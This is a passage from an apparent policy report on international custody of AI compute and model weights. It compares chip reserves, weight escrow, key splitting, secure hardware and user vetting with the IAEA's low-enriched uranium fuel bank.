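Physical wear is the smaller problem. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects failure records from several large clusters of GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip). The best-known record comes from Meta, which had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Faulty processors and memory caused 220 of them, a rate of about nine a year for every hundred chips. But a stoppage does not necessarily mean that a chip is ruined, since most memory errors clear after a restart.

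Replacement rates are much lower. On Delta, a cluster at the US supercomputing centre NCSA, operators replaced 0.82 percent of the H100s a year and 0.36 percent of the A100s, the previous model. These rates are based on only six replaced cards, but a larger record is consistent with them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, a still older model, for five and a half years at over 80 percent use. Only 0.4 percent of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

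Chips usually leave service for reasons other than failure. Google and Microsoft have retired old Nvidia models from their clouds after roughly seven to nine years, and according to Zeoli, none were retired because they had stopped working. Nvidia also ends software support for old chips. In August 2025 it dropped the V100's generation, then eight years old, from new versions of CUDA, the software through which programs use its chips. A custodian could therefore own working chips that cannot run current software.

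Chips' working lives at the frontier are about half as long. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the release of the last frontier model trained on it. A custodian that bought a chip one year after its release could expect about three years of use at the frontier. Later, electricity and cooling may cost more than the market pays for the chip's output. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that the chip's resale value then approaches zero, whatever value its owner's accounts show.

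A shortage has kept old chips well above that point so far in 2026. In May, 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026) quoted Nvidia's finance chief as saying that rents had already risen by 20 percent for the H100 and 15 percent for the A100, which dates from 2020. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Resale prices have been less steady. Used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, but prices fell sharply as supply recovered, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. On 1 October, Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported that banks and investors value AI chips lower than Nvidia does.

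High rental prices would help a custodian that wanted to sell its old chips, but they would not bring those chips any closer to the performance of the newest ones, because an A100 does the same number of calculations per second whatever it rents for.

### What a chip needs before it works

A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI notes that where the grid cannot supply enough power, expensive chips sit in warehouses.

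A country that received chips without a data center to put them in could wait two years to switch them on. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compared ten countries on the time from project approval to running chips. The average was about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest, and 24 in the United States, while most countries took two to three years. The LEU Bank's customers, by contrast, already have reactors, and its first delivery took a little over four weeks to travel from France to Kazakhstan.

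A finished site also needs skilled staff and good software. Meta's training run stopped 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Training at that scale is possible only if engineers can find faults quickly and restart from a recent saved copy.

### How fast a fixed stock falls behind

Suppose a custodian buys enough chips to match today's largest training run, and the computation used in the largest runs grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the stock can supply 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of the computation the largest run then requires. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts *g* at 5 for language models since 2020. At that rate, the stock could supply 20 percent after one year, 4 percent after two and 0.8 percent after three. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for *g* is 4 to 6, which puts the three-year figure between 0.5 and 1.6 percent.

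This calculation slightly overstates how fast the hardware would fall behind, because some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, and the reserve's users could run their jobs for longer too. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Excluding that increase, training compute grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. But this adjustment may not apply for much longer. On current trends, runs will reach about nine months in around 2027, and beyond that length a developer would probably do better to start later.

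Other yardsticks give slower decay. The table shows how a stock bought today would compare on each of them, using Epoch AI's growth rates.

| What the stock is compared with | Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 5× | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| The same, leaving out longer runs | 3.6× | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× | 40% | 16% | 6% |
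| Computing power that a dollar buys | 1.49× | 67% | 45% | 30% |

The last row shows that after three years, new hardware with the same computing power would cost 30 percent of the original price.

How quickly a reserve loses value therefore depends on what the custodian promises its members. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may need no more computation in three years than it does now, and perhaps less if its model becomes more efficient. A stock that covered such services would keep its value fairly well, much as 90 tonnes of LEU still fills a reactor. A promise that members could keep training frontier models would be nearly worthless within two years unless the custodian kept buying new hardware.

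Running AI agents probably falls between these cases. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A stock of old chips might therefore fall behind faster at running agents than its raw speed suggests, unless the improvements behind that growth also work on old chips.

### The scale of the bill

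Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest US technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion. A reserve equal to only 1 percent of that year's spending would cost $6.7 billion, about 45 times the $150 million that donors pledged to the LEU Bank.

The LEU Bank's $150 million budget would buy little computing power. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, it would buy about 4,400 chips, with nothing left for servers, networks or a building. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but even at three times as much, the budget would buy less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

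A more realistic size for an international reserve might be a 100-megawatt site, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. It would hold about 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, based on the conversion in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. A custodian could provide this capacity by keeping idle chips and replacing them over time, by running a busy site whose users must give up capacity in an emergency, or by paying commercial operators to hold capacity for it.

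### An idle reserve, constantly renewed

An idle reserve would copy the fuel bank most closely, but it would be very expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month. Leaving it idle for a little over three weeks would forgo as much money as the LEU Bank's entire funding. Keeping the chips in a warehouse would avoid tying up a powered site, but nobody could use them quickly.

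Renewal costs depend on what the custodian has promised to maintain. Suppose it spends $1 billion on chips and wants to keep pace with the frontier. At the slower growth rate of 3.6 times a year, it has to add 2.6 times its existing stock in the first year. By then a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power, so the additional chips cost about $1.7 billion. The next two years cost $4.1 billion and $9.9 billion, even if every old chip keeps working. A custodian funded by donations could not sustain this for long.

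If the custodian promised only a fixed amount of computation, it could replace the whole stock after four years for about a fifth of the original price, or $200 million. That is affordable, but it assumes that computing power keeps getting cheaper at the recent rate, which current prices give reason to doubt. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia has told large customers to expect increases of more than 15 percent on servers shipping in early 2027, because memory costs more.

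In a shortage, the chips already in the reserve would still work, which is the main argument for owning them, but the custodian would struggle to replace them. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, comes mostly from three companies. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers took over 90 percent of it in 2025, by value, along with over 90 percent of the capacity for a key step in assembling the chips. A custodian would be a small customer of those designers, competing with companies that order years ahead. If it did get chips, it would be taking them from a tight market and leaving them unused, which is hard to reconcile with the fuel bank's principle of not disturbing normal trade. The custodian's own members would probably press it to use the chips.

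Stockpiling can make sense when buyers know roughly when supply will stop. Epoch AI cites reports that Chinese companies built up stocks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, ahead of US export controls. The companies could expect to use the memory fairly soon. An international custodian would have no such date, and its stock might be years old when somebody needed it.

### A working pool whose users make way

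A pool would run at full capacity in normal times. Researchers, companies or governments would use it on the condition that the operator could suspend their work if a member lost its ordinary supply. Their fees would pay for new chips, which would keep the hardware reasonably current. Because the pool would already be running, the staff would know how to operate it when a member needed it.

Some kinds of work can stop at short notice. Large training runs do so every few hours when hardware fails, then resume from a saved copy, so a developer displaced in an emergency would lose a little work and face a long wait. Cloud companies already sell interruptible time, known as spot capacity. Services that answer users in real time are much harder to suspend. An operator could set aside part of the pool for research and training jobs that can wait, and count only that part as its emergency reserve.

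Turning over a tenth of a 100-megawatt site for three months in an emergency would cost only about $60 million in lost income, at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. The member that needed the capacity could pay this, as a customer of the LEU Bank pays to restock it. The initial investment is a larger obstacle. Even at the H100's launch price, 48,000 chips would cost $1.6 billion, and current chips cost more.

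There may also be limited time to set up such a pool. Epoch AI finds that the top frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so many other users could in principle join. But it expects those developers' share to grow, perhaps substantially within a few years.

A pool would work best when one member loses its supplier and the rest of the market is normal, because the displaced users could rent elsewhere. They could not do so in a general shortage like that of early 2026, when, according to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip and those who had it would not give it up. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per chip for spot capacity on one of Amazon's newer systems. In such a shortage, displaced users would bear the full burden of the emergency, so they would have a strong incentive to argue that there was no emergency. If several members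 lost their supply at once, their claims could also exceed the capacity that the pool can safely take from other users.

### Capacity reserved from commercial operators

The custodian could own nothing and instead buy the right to use commercial capacity when a member needs it. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute at $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, 100 megawatts costs $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, so the LEU Bank's $150 million would cover six to eight weeks. The revenue estimate from Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies a rent about twice as high. They used current market prices, while the big developers buy in bulk on long contracts, which may explain part of the gap.

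Reserving a small amount of computing power is affordable. In mid-October 2026, H100 chips rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, renting a thousand for a year would cost between $24 million and $31 million. That could keep a few public services running, but it would not be enough to train a frontier model.

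These prices are for chips that the customer uses, not for a right to call on capacity in an emergency. An operator could provide that right by leaving chips idle and charging close to full rent, or by letting another customer use them and removing that customer when the custodian called on them. The second option is cheaper, but it is a privately managed displaceable pool, with the same weakness in a general shortage.

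A reservation is valuable if it is signed before a shortage, because the operator has promised working machines at the old price. A buyer who starts looking later may find none. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 chips of the H100's generation, half of the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

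Reservations could also fail if the machines are delayed or never built. SemiAnalysis reports that the jump in memory prices led some operators to slow down or abandon planned clusters, so a custodian that reserved machines that do not yet exist could end up with compensation instead of computing power. A careful custodian would reserve only capacity that is already running, from several operators, with contracts that end in different years. These precautions would not help if an operator's own government forbade it to supply the computing power.

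A working pool looks like the best basis for assured supply, with some commercial reservations elsewhere as a backup. An idle stock is worth considering only for a small, fixed set of essential services.

### Taking chips out of use

Depreciation helps, however, when the purpose is sequestration. Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium will be as close to weapons grade in a century as it is today, so a custodian has to guard it indefinitely or dilute it. A store of AI chips becomes less worth seizing each year. If computing power at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, chips that match the frontier today will provide less than 1 percent of its computing power in three years, and a government that seized them then would gain little on its rivals.

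This protection would disappear under a treaty that halted larger training runs, such as the one drafted by Scher and colleagues. The stored chips would no longer fall behind the frontier, and better algorithms would make them more useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a store with a tenth of the computing power needed today to train a particular dangerous model would have enough after about two years, and one with a hundredth would have enough after a little more than four.

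Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A custodian that allowed only for the average rate could be unprepared for such a jump.

Stored chips can therefore become less useful to a state that wants to outdo its rivals, because the rivals have newer machines. But they can also become more dangerous in the hands of anyone who wants a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, because that ability takes less computation every year. According to Sastry and colleagues, controls on compute in general may likewise affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it does. Storage would give people time to prepare defences, and its value would depend on how they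 used that time.

Destroying chips would prevent their later use more reliably than storing them, since the low failure rates suggest that most stored chips would still work when better algorithms arrived. Scher and colleagues consider a world that had decommissioned both its AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to build the chips and industry it lacked. They chose instead to leave chips in use at monitored sites, partly because people would keep the benefits of existing AI and governments are more likely to accept it.

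A custodian cannot store or destroy chips it never receives. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the computing power in the country.

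## Can model weights be held in custody when they can be copied?

When a smuggler takes a chip, somebody's stock is one chip short, and a careful count can reveal the loss. Nuclear accounting works on the same principle. Inspectors take the amount of uranium a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find at the end. Any difference too large to be measurement error must be explained. The LEU Bank is easy to check because inspectors can count and weigh its 60 cylinders.

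A custodian can't detect the theft of model weights by checking its stock, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The custodian can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, but a matching fingerprint proves only that its own copy is intact. Sastry and colleagues call trained models non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's, and consider them inherently difficult to control.

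Returning stolen weights does not undo the theft. If police recover stolen uranium and send it back, the thief no longer has it and the custodian's inventory is complete again. A thief who hands over a drive of stolen weights may have kept another copy, and no inspection can prove that the last copy is gone. Custody of weights therefore requires control of every copy, whereas possession is enough for uranium.

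### How fast and how often weights are copied

A model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each weight is stored in one byte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, would transfer it in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in October 2026, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per weight, transferring it would take 40 minutes.

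A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a custodian whose site sends out only text can use a narrow connection. An answer of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a terabyte equals roughly 170 million such answers. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to leave, which gives the operator time to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly suggests that a group of 128 chips could have an outside connection wide enough for text but too narrow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. The custodian would still have to control what people carry out of the building.

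A custodian would also have many copies to guard. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and an operator would probably use 16. A site that ran the model on 16,000 H100s would have 1,000 copies in working memory, plus those in storage. The copies that developers save during training need guarding too, since the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model.

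### Holding the only copies

Under exclusive custody, an international body holds every copy of a model. Both sequestration and a monopoly on frontier AI require this. Having a developer hand over a finished model is not enough, because nobody could verify that the developer had deleted every other copy. Exclusive custody is credible only if the body controls the weights from the first day of training, including all intermediate copies. The organization proposed in "Intelsat for AGI", which would own its models and divide the encrypted weights among its founders, could have this control from the start. Belfield's joint project would give up exclusivity as soon as it sent weights to licensed operators.

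An exclusive custodian can still let people use the model by running it on its own machines and answering their requests. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ways to monitor how people use a model, with strong security keeping the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. But users have no other source if the custodian fails, refuses them or loses its site, for instance because the host state seizes it. Exclusive custody is therefore a poor basis for assured supply unless the custodian has sites in several countries, and each additional site increases the risk that the weights leak.

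### A copy outside the developer's hands

A developer can also keep its model and give somebody else a copy. In 2025, OpenAI gave a copy of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory announced that August that its Venado supercomputer was running the model on a classified network for researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

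The announcement leaves out how the weights got there. In Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, journalist Joshua Keating (2026) reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating toured the laboratory in January 2026, so he did not witness the delivery, and his article does not name a source for the briefcases.

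The weights of OpenAI's o3 were easy to carry in hand luggage, but Los Alamos could use them only because it already had Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine a graphics processor with an ordinary one. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before the laboratory announced that o3 was running. According to Vox, moving Venado to a secure network cut off several research projects that had been using it.

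Los Alamos used its copy of o3 while OpenAI kept selling the model to everyone else. Under escrow, the holder would instead leave the copy unused until customers lost their normal access. Companies that depend on specialised software have long made such arrangements for its source code, in case the supplier goes out of business.

Escrow is the closest equivalent of the LEU Bank for model weights, and it benefits from weights being easy to copy. A developer can deposit a copy and keep full use of the model. Unlike a stock of uranium, that copy can also serve any number of countries at the same time, if they have the chips. But to be useful in a dispute, a deposit needs a clear rule for its release, enough compute to run the model, and frequent replacement.

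### When to release the spare

An interruption in uranium supply is fairly easy to recognise because a shipment does not arrive. But an AI supplier can cut a customer off gradually by slowing the service, raising the price, removing some functions, or keeping its newest model for customers at home. A workable condition for releasing the weights would have to be measurable, such as 30 days without service at an agreed speed, and exclude customers who had not paid or had broken the terms of use.

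Developers would want a narrow condition for releasing the weights because they could not undo a release. The country would still have the weights after the dispute ended, and it could remove the model's safeguards. The custodian could avoid both problems by running the spare copy itself and giving the country access until normal service resumed. In the meantime, the country would depend on the custodian instead of the developer.

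### What it takes to run the spare

Running a large model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes dozens of AI chips. The model uses only about 104 billion of its 3 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). But all 3 trillion must be in memory, because different tokens need different ones. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take 38 H100s. Six eight-chip servers, with 48 H100s between them, would leave some room for users' data. Renting 48 H100s costs about $1.15 million a year at the mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip per hour.

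That is the minimum cost of running the model, and it covers a few hundred users. A model does roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token, or 208 billion in this case. If each chip performs 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, about a tenth of its peak, 48 chips produce around 23,000 tokens a second, enough for about 460 AI agents at 50 tokens a second each. A country running 100,000 agents at once would need about 10,400 chips, at a cost of $250 million a year.

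These figures are rough because operators differ widely in how much work they get out of a chip, but storing a spare copy of the weights costs almost nothing, while running it for a whole country requires a large data centre. An escrow agreement without reserved computing capacity would therefore give a country little protection. A computing pool that serves ordinary users but suspends them in an emergency could run the copy. Its staff would also need the developer's serving software and instructions, and some practice with both.

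### How often to replace it

Unlike stored uranium, a deposited model loses much of its value within months, because open-weight models catch up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. If a developer deposited its best model once a year, the deposited copy would be better than free alternatives for only about four months of that year.

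The developer would therefore have to deposit each new model on release. That might be the hardest term to enforce, since a developer that expected a dispute could delay the deposit. The custodian would also have to run the deposited model on an isolated machine and compare its answers with those of the public service, to check that it was the right model.

An outdated spare can still be useful to some customers. A hospital that has spent a year testing a model for reading scans may prefer that exact model to a slightly better one it has never tried. The spare ensures that such customers can keep using the model they tested, and the developer could leave the deposited copy unchanged until those customers moved to a newer model.

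### Splitting the key

A spare copy of the weights held in escrow can be encrypted, which scrambles the file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. The custodian then mainly has to guard the key, and can keep copies of the scrambled file in several countries without much risk. But whoever holds the key can open the file alone. Key splitting prevents this by dividing the key among several holders, so that a set number of them must cooperate to open the file.

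Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Somebody picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line's values are 10, 13 and 16. Each of the three holders receives the remainder when one of these values is divided by 11, so their shares are 10, 2 and 5.

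Any two holders can recover the secret. The first two see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. The first and third see a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

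A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but every secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with some slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. Real systems use far larger numbers. To require more than two holders, they replace the line with a curve that takes, for example, at least six points to determine.

If any six of nine holders can open the file, then any four can keep it closed by refusing, and the file is lost for good if four shares disappear. Requiring more holders to agree suits sequestration because it makes an unauthorised opening less likely, but it is a weakness for assured supply because a few governments could block a release to a country they dislike.

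Splitting the key protects weights in storage, but not while a model is running. The chips need unencrypted weights, so the key holders must first combine their shares and decrypt the file. From then on, whoever controls the machine could copy the weights or keep the key. Key splitting therefore works well for a spare copy that stays encrypted for years but poorly for a model in constant use. It also has no effect on unencrypted copies that the developer holds.

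### Secure hardware

Special hardware can reduce this exposure. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that decrypts data internally and keeps it hidden even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's version for its AI chips is called Confidential Computing.

The key holders would also need proof that a distant machine has this protection, which remote attestation is meant to provide. The chip signs a statement of what software it has loaded, using a private key stored in the chip. Each holder checks the signature and confirms that the software is the version everyone approved, then sends a share that only this chip can read. The chip combines the shares, decrypts the weights internally, and outputs only the model's answers. Scher and Thiergart propose the same tools for testing models across borders, because two governments could agree on the code that will run without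 seeing each other's secrets. In an escrow scheme, attestation could also help show that a deposited model is the one the developer is selling.

All of this depends on the chip being secure. If somebody extracted its private key, the statements signed with it would prove nothing. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They were more hopeful about adding a separate secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought one version of this could be ready for existing chips in less than two years.

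Progress since then appears slow. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips and rated how close each was to use. He placed designs that meter a chip's work, including the secure-processor approach, among those that still need research and lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment four more years.

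Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, and that it should be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with the IAEA's seals. That standard is sensible for counting chips, because inspectors who see a broken seal can search for missing chips and may still find them. It is too weak for weights, because by the time the custodian sees the broken seal, a copy may already be in another country, and an inspection cannot recover it.

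Secure hardware also requires trust in the company that designs the chips and vouches for their keys. Nvidia is a US company, so a country that wants protection against a US cut-off may not accept Nvidia's assurances. A custodian of weights would need a data centre that all parties trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### How secure weights are now

The usual yardstick for the security of weights dates from 2024, when Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each is named for the attackers it should probably stop:

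- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or do not single out the target
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the standard operations of the most capable states
- SL5: those states' top-priority operations.

In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3. In a later talk, *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart said she thought most frontier developers had almost completed SL2 and were moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since companies do not publish their level.

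The top level, SL5, remains a goal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), starting with facilities, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare. The standard contains 43 controls, built on the US government's general catalogue of security measures, and sets a target date of 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nevo also calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

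An international custodian of frontier weights would probably need SL5 security, because several governments would have a strong reason to steal them. It might not be able to reach that level alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports RAND's finding that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. A US project can get that help from US agencies, but an international body would have to accept it from one or more member states, whose agencies would then know its defences better than anyone. It would also have to hire from many countries and vet people whose governments may want the weights.

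How hard it is to protect the weights depends on what the custodian does with them. An encrypted spare copy on an offline machine, with the key split among several holders, is far easier to protect than a model that serves millions of users. A custodian with a small budget could probably protect an offline copy well before it could protect a model in public use.

### Capability spreads without theft

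Even perfect custody of one model would not keep its abilities scarce, because other developers can reach the same level by training their own models on its answers, making the same discoveries themselves, or building on published weights.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, and the new model acquires some of the same skills without anyone copying the weights. Secure hardware offers only partial protection because the answers have to leave the machine to be useful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists secure hardware, watermarks in the output, records of where models come from, and legal liability as partial remedies. A custodian that offers broad access, as a supplier should, also gives imitators more answers to train on.

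It is hard to tell how much imitation contributes. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away its performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI, as a competitor, would have had reason to credit its own models. He judged Kimi K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026 at programming tasks.

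Rediscovery is even harder to prevent. A developer can concentrate its weights on a few secure servers, but the techniques and know-how behind better models are spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of this knowledge can leak in a conversation. A rival may also reach the same idea independently. Someone who learns how an enrichment plant works still has to build one, but a developer that learns a better training method can use it on the chips it already has.

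### How far behind open models are

The spread of capability is easiest to measure in open-weight releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures a similar gap in days, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's figures for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

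| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier frontier scores | 93 days |
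| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap between public and private test results suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, so the shortest estimates may understate the lag. The figures also cover only released models, and a developer's unreleased models could be further ahead. Four to eight months seems a reasonable working range for the lag in general capability, and this limits how long a custodian could keep an ability scarce by holding closed weights alone.

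Open weights are also an alternative to escrow for assuring supply, because no supplier can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. Gomes argues that such models are among the most practical routes to AI independence for poorer countries, few of which can train their own. He thinks one country's restrictions are unlikely to stop them from spreading, because other countries also publish models and copies are easy to share. Countries still need hardware to run the models, however. A study he cites found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs.

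### Publishing weights once better models exist

Developers could assure customers more simply by publishing each model's weights after better models have replaced it. Customers would not need a custodian, a release condition or key holders. Moonshot does something like this with a very short delay. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

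The case for publication depends heavily on how long the developer waits. If it waits until open models have matched its own, publication adds little danger and little supply, because anyone who wants that level of ability can already get it. The main gain would be more choice, for example for a government that does not want to rely on a Chinese model. Earlier publication would give customers a better model than they could otherwise download, but it would also give that model to people who would misuse it.

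A model's ability to cause harm does not shrink when a stronger one appears, so the existence of better models is also the wrong test of safety. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model months behind the frontier in cyber skills, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It built them from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Ball said he might accept the publication of models as risky as Kimi K3 but was surprised that China accepted it.

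A safer rule would allow a model's weights to be published only if open models of similar ability already exist and tests show that the model gives little help with the worst kinds of harm. The second condition needs a wide margin for error, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of old models and no developer can recall published weights. Models that met both conditions could replace older deposits in escrow, so the custodian would have to guard only the most recent ones.

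## Who would decide what users may run on an international pool?

The LEU Bank assesses a buyer once, when a state asks for uranium, and reactor fuel has one main use. The operator of an international compute pool would have to keep assessing its users, because they could switch between very different jobs without telling anyone. A user could summarise patient records in the morning and search a commercial bank's software for weaknesses on the same chips in the afternoon.

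The operator would therefore need rules on which states are eligible, which users in those states may have accounts, and which workloads (the jobs that users run) are allowed. Member governments could set the conditions for states in advance, as the IAEA's Board did for the LEU Bank, and leave decisions about users and workloads to technical staff and outside experts.

### Eligible states

The IAEA can base eligibility partly on its inspectors' findings, but no international body publishes comparable findings about a country's AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's verification tools. One counterpart is a confidential inventory of chips, servers, memory and networking equipment that data-centre operators would submit to an international authority. She rated its feasibility low because no authority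 has the power to demand such inventories.

A pool could require states to file the inventory in order to become members and get access. Without inspectors, though, it would have to take each inventory on trust. In its early years, the pool could check whether a state had signed the agreement, paid its dues and kept past promises to the pool, but it would learn little about what the state does with its own chips.

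The rules for states could treat training and inference differently. A user can keep the weights it trains, but the operator can withdraw access to inference. A pool could therefore let a state it has doubts about run finished models but not train new ones.

### Admitted users

Banks must verify who their customers are, and the pool's operator could do the same for individual users. Ansari describes a version for cloud companies, which would check a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. He considers it achievable in the near term and sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

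These checks suit training better than inference. Few users want a large training run, so staff can interview the team and ask for a plan that states the model's size and data sources. But a single inference account may serve thousands of people. If a hospital network holds the account, the operator has to rely on the network to control what its doctors do, and can at most require it to keep records and name a responsible person.

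Users may also split a large job into small ones. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A pool could detect this more easily than competing cloud companies could, because one operator sees every account and can add up the chip-hours of accounts with the same owner. The operator can do this without looking at anyone's code or data, but it cannot count chips that the user rents elsewhere.

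### Permitted workloads

Training is fairly easy to measure from ordinary usage records. The operator multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s do about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days, the level above which the draft superintelligence treaty would ban training.

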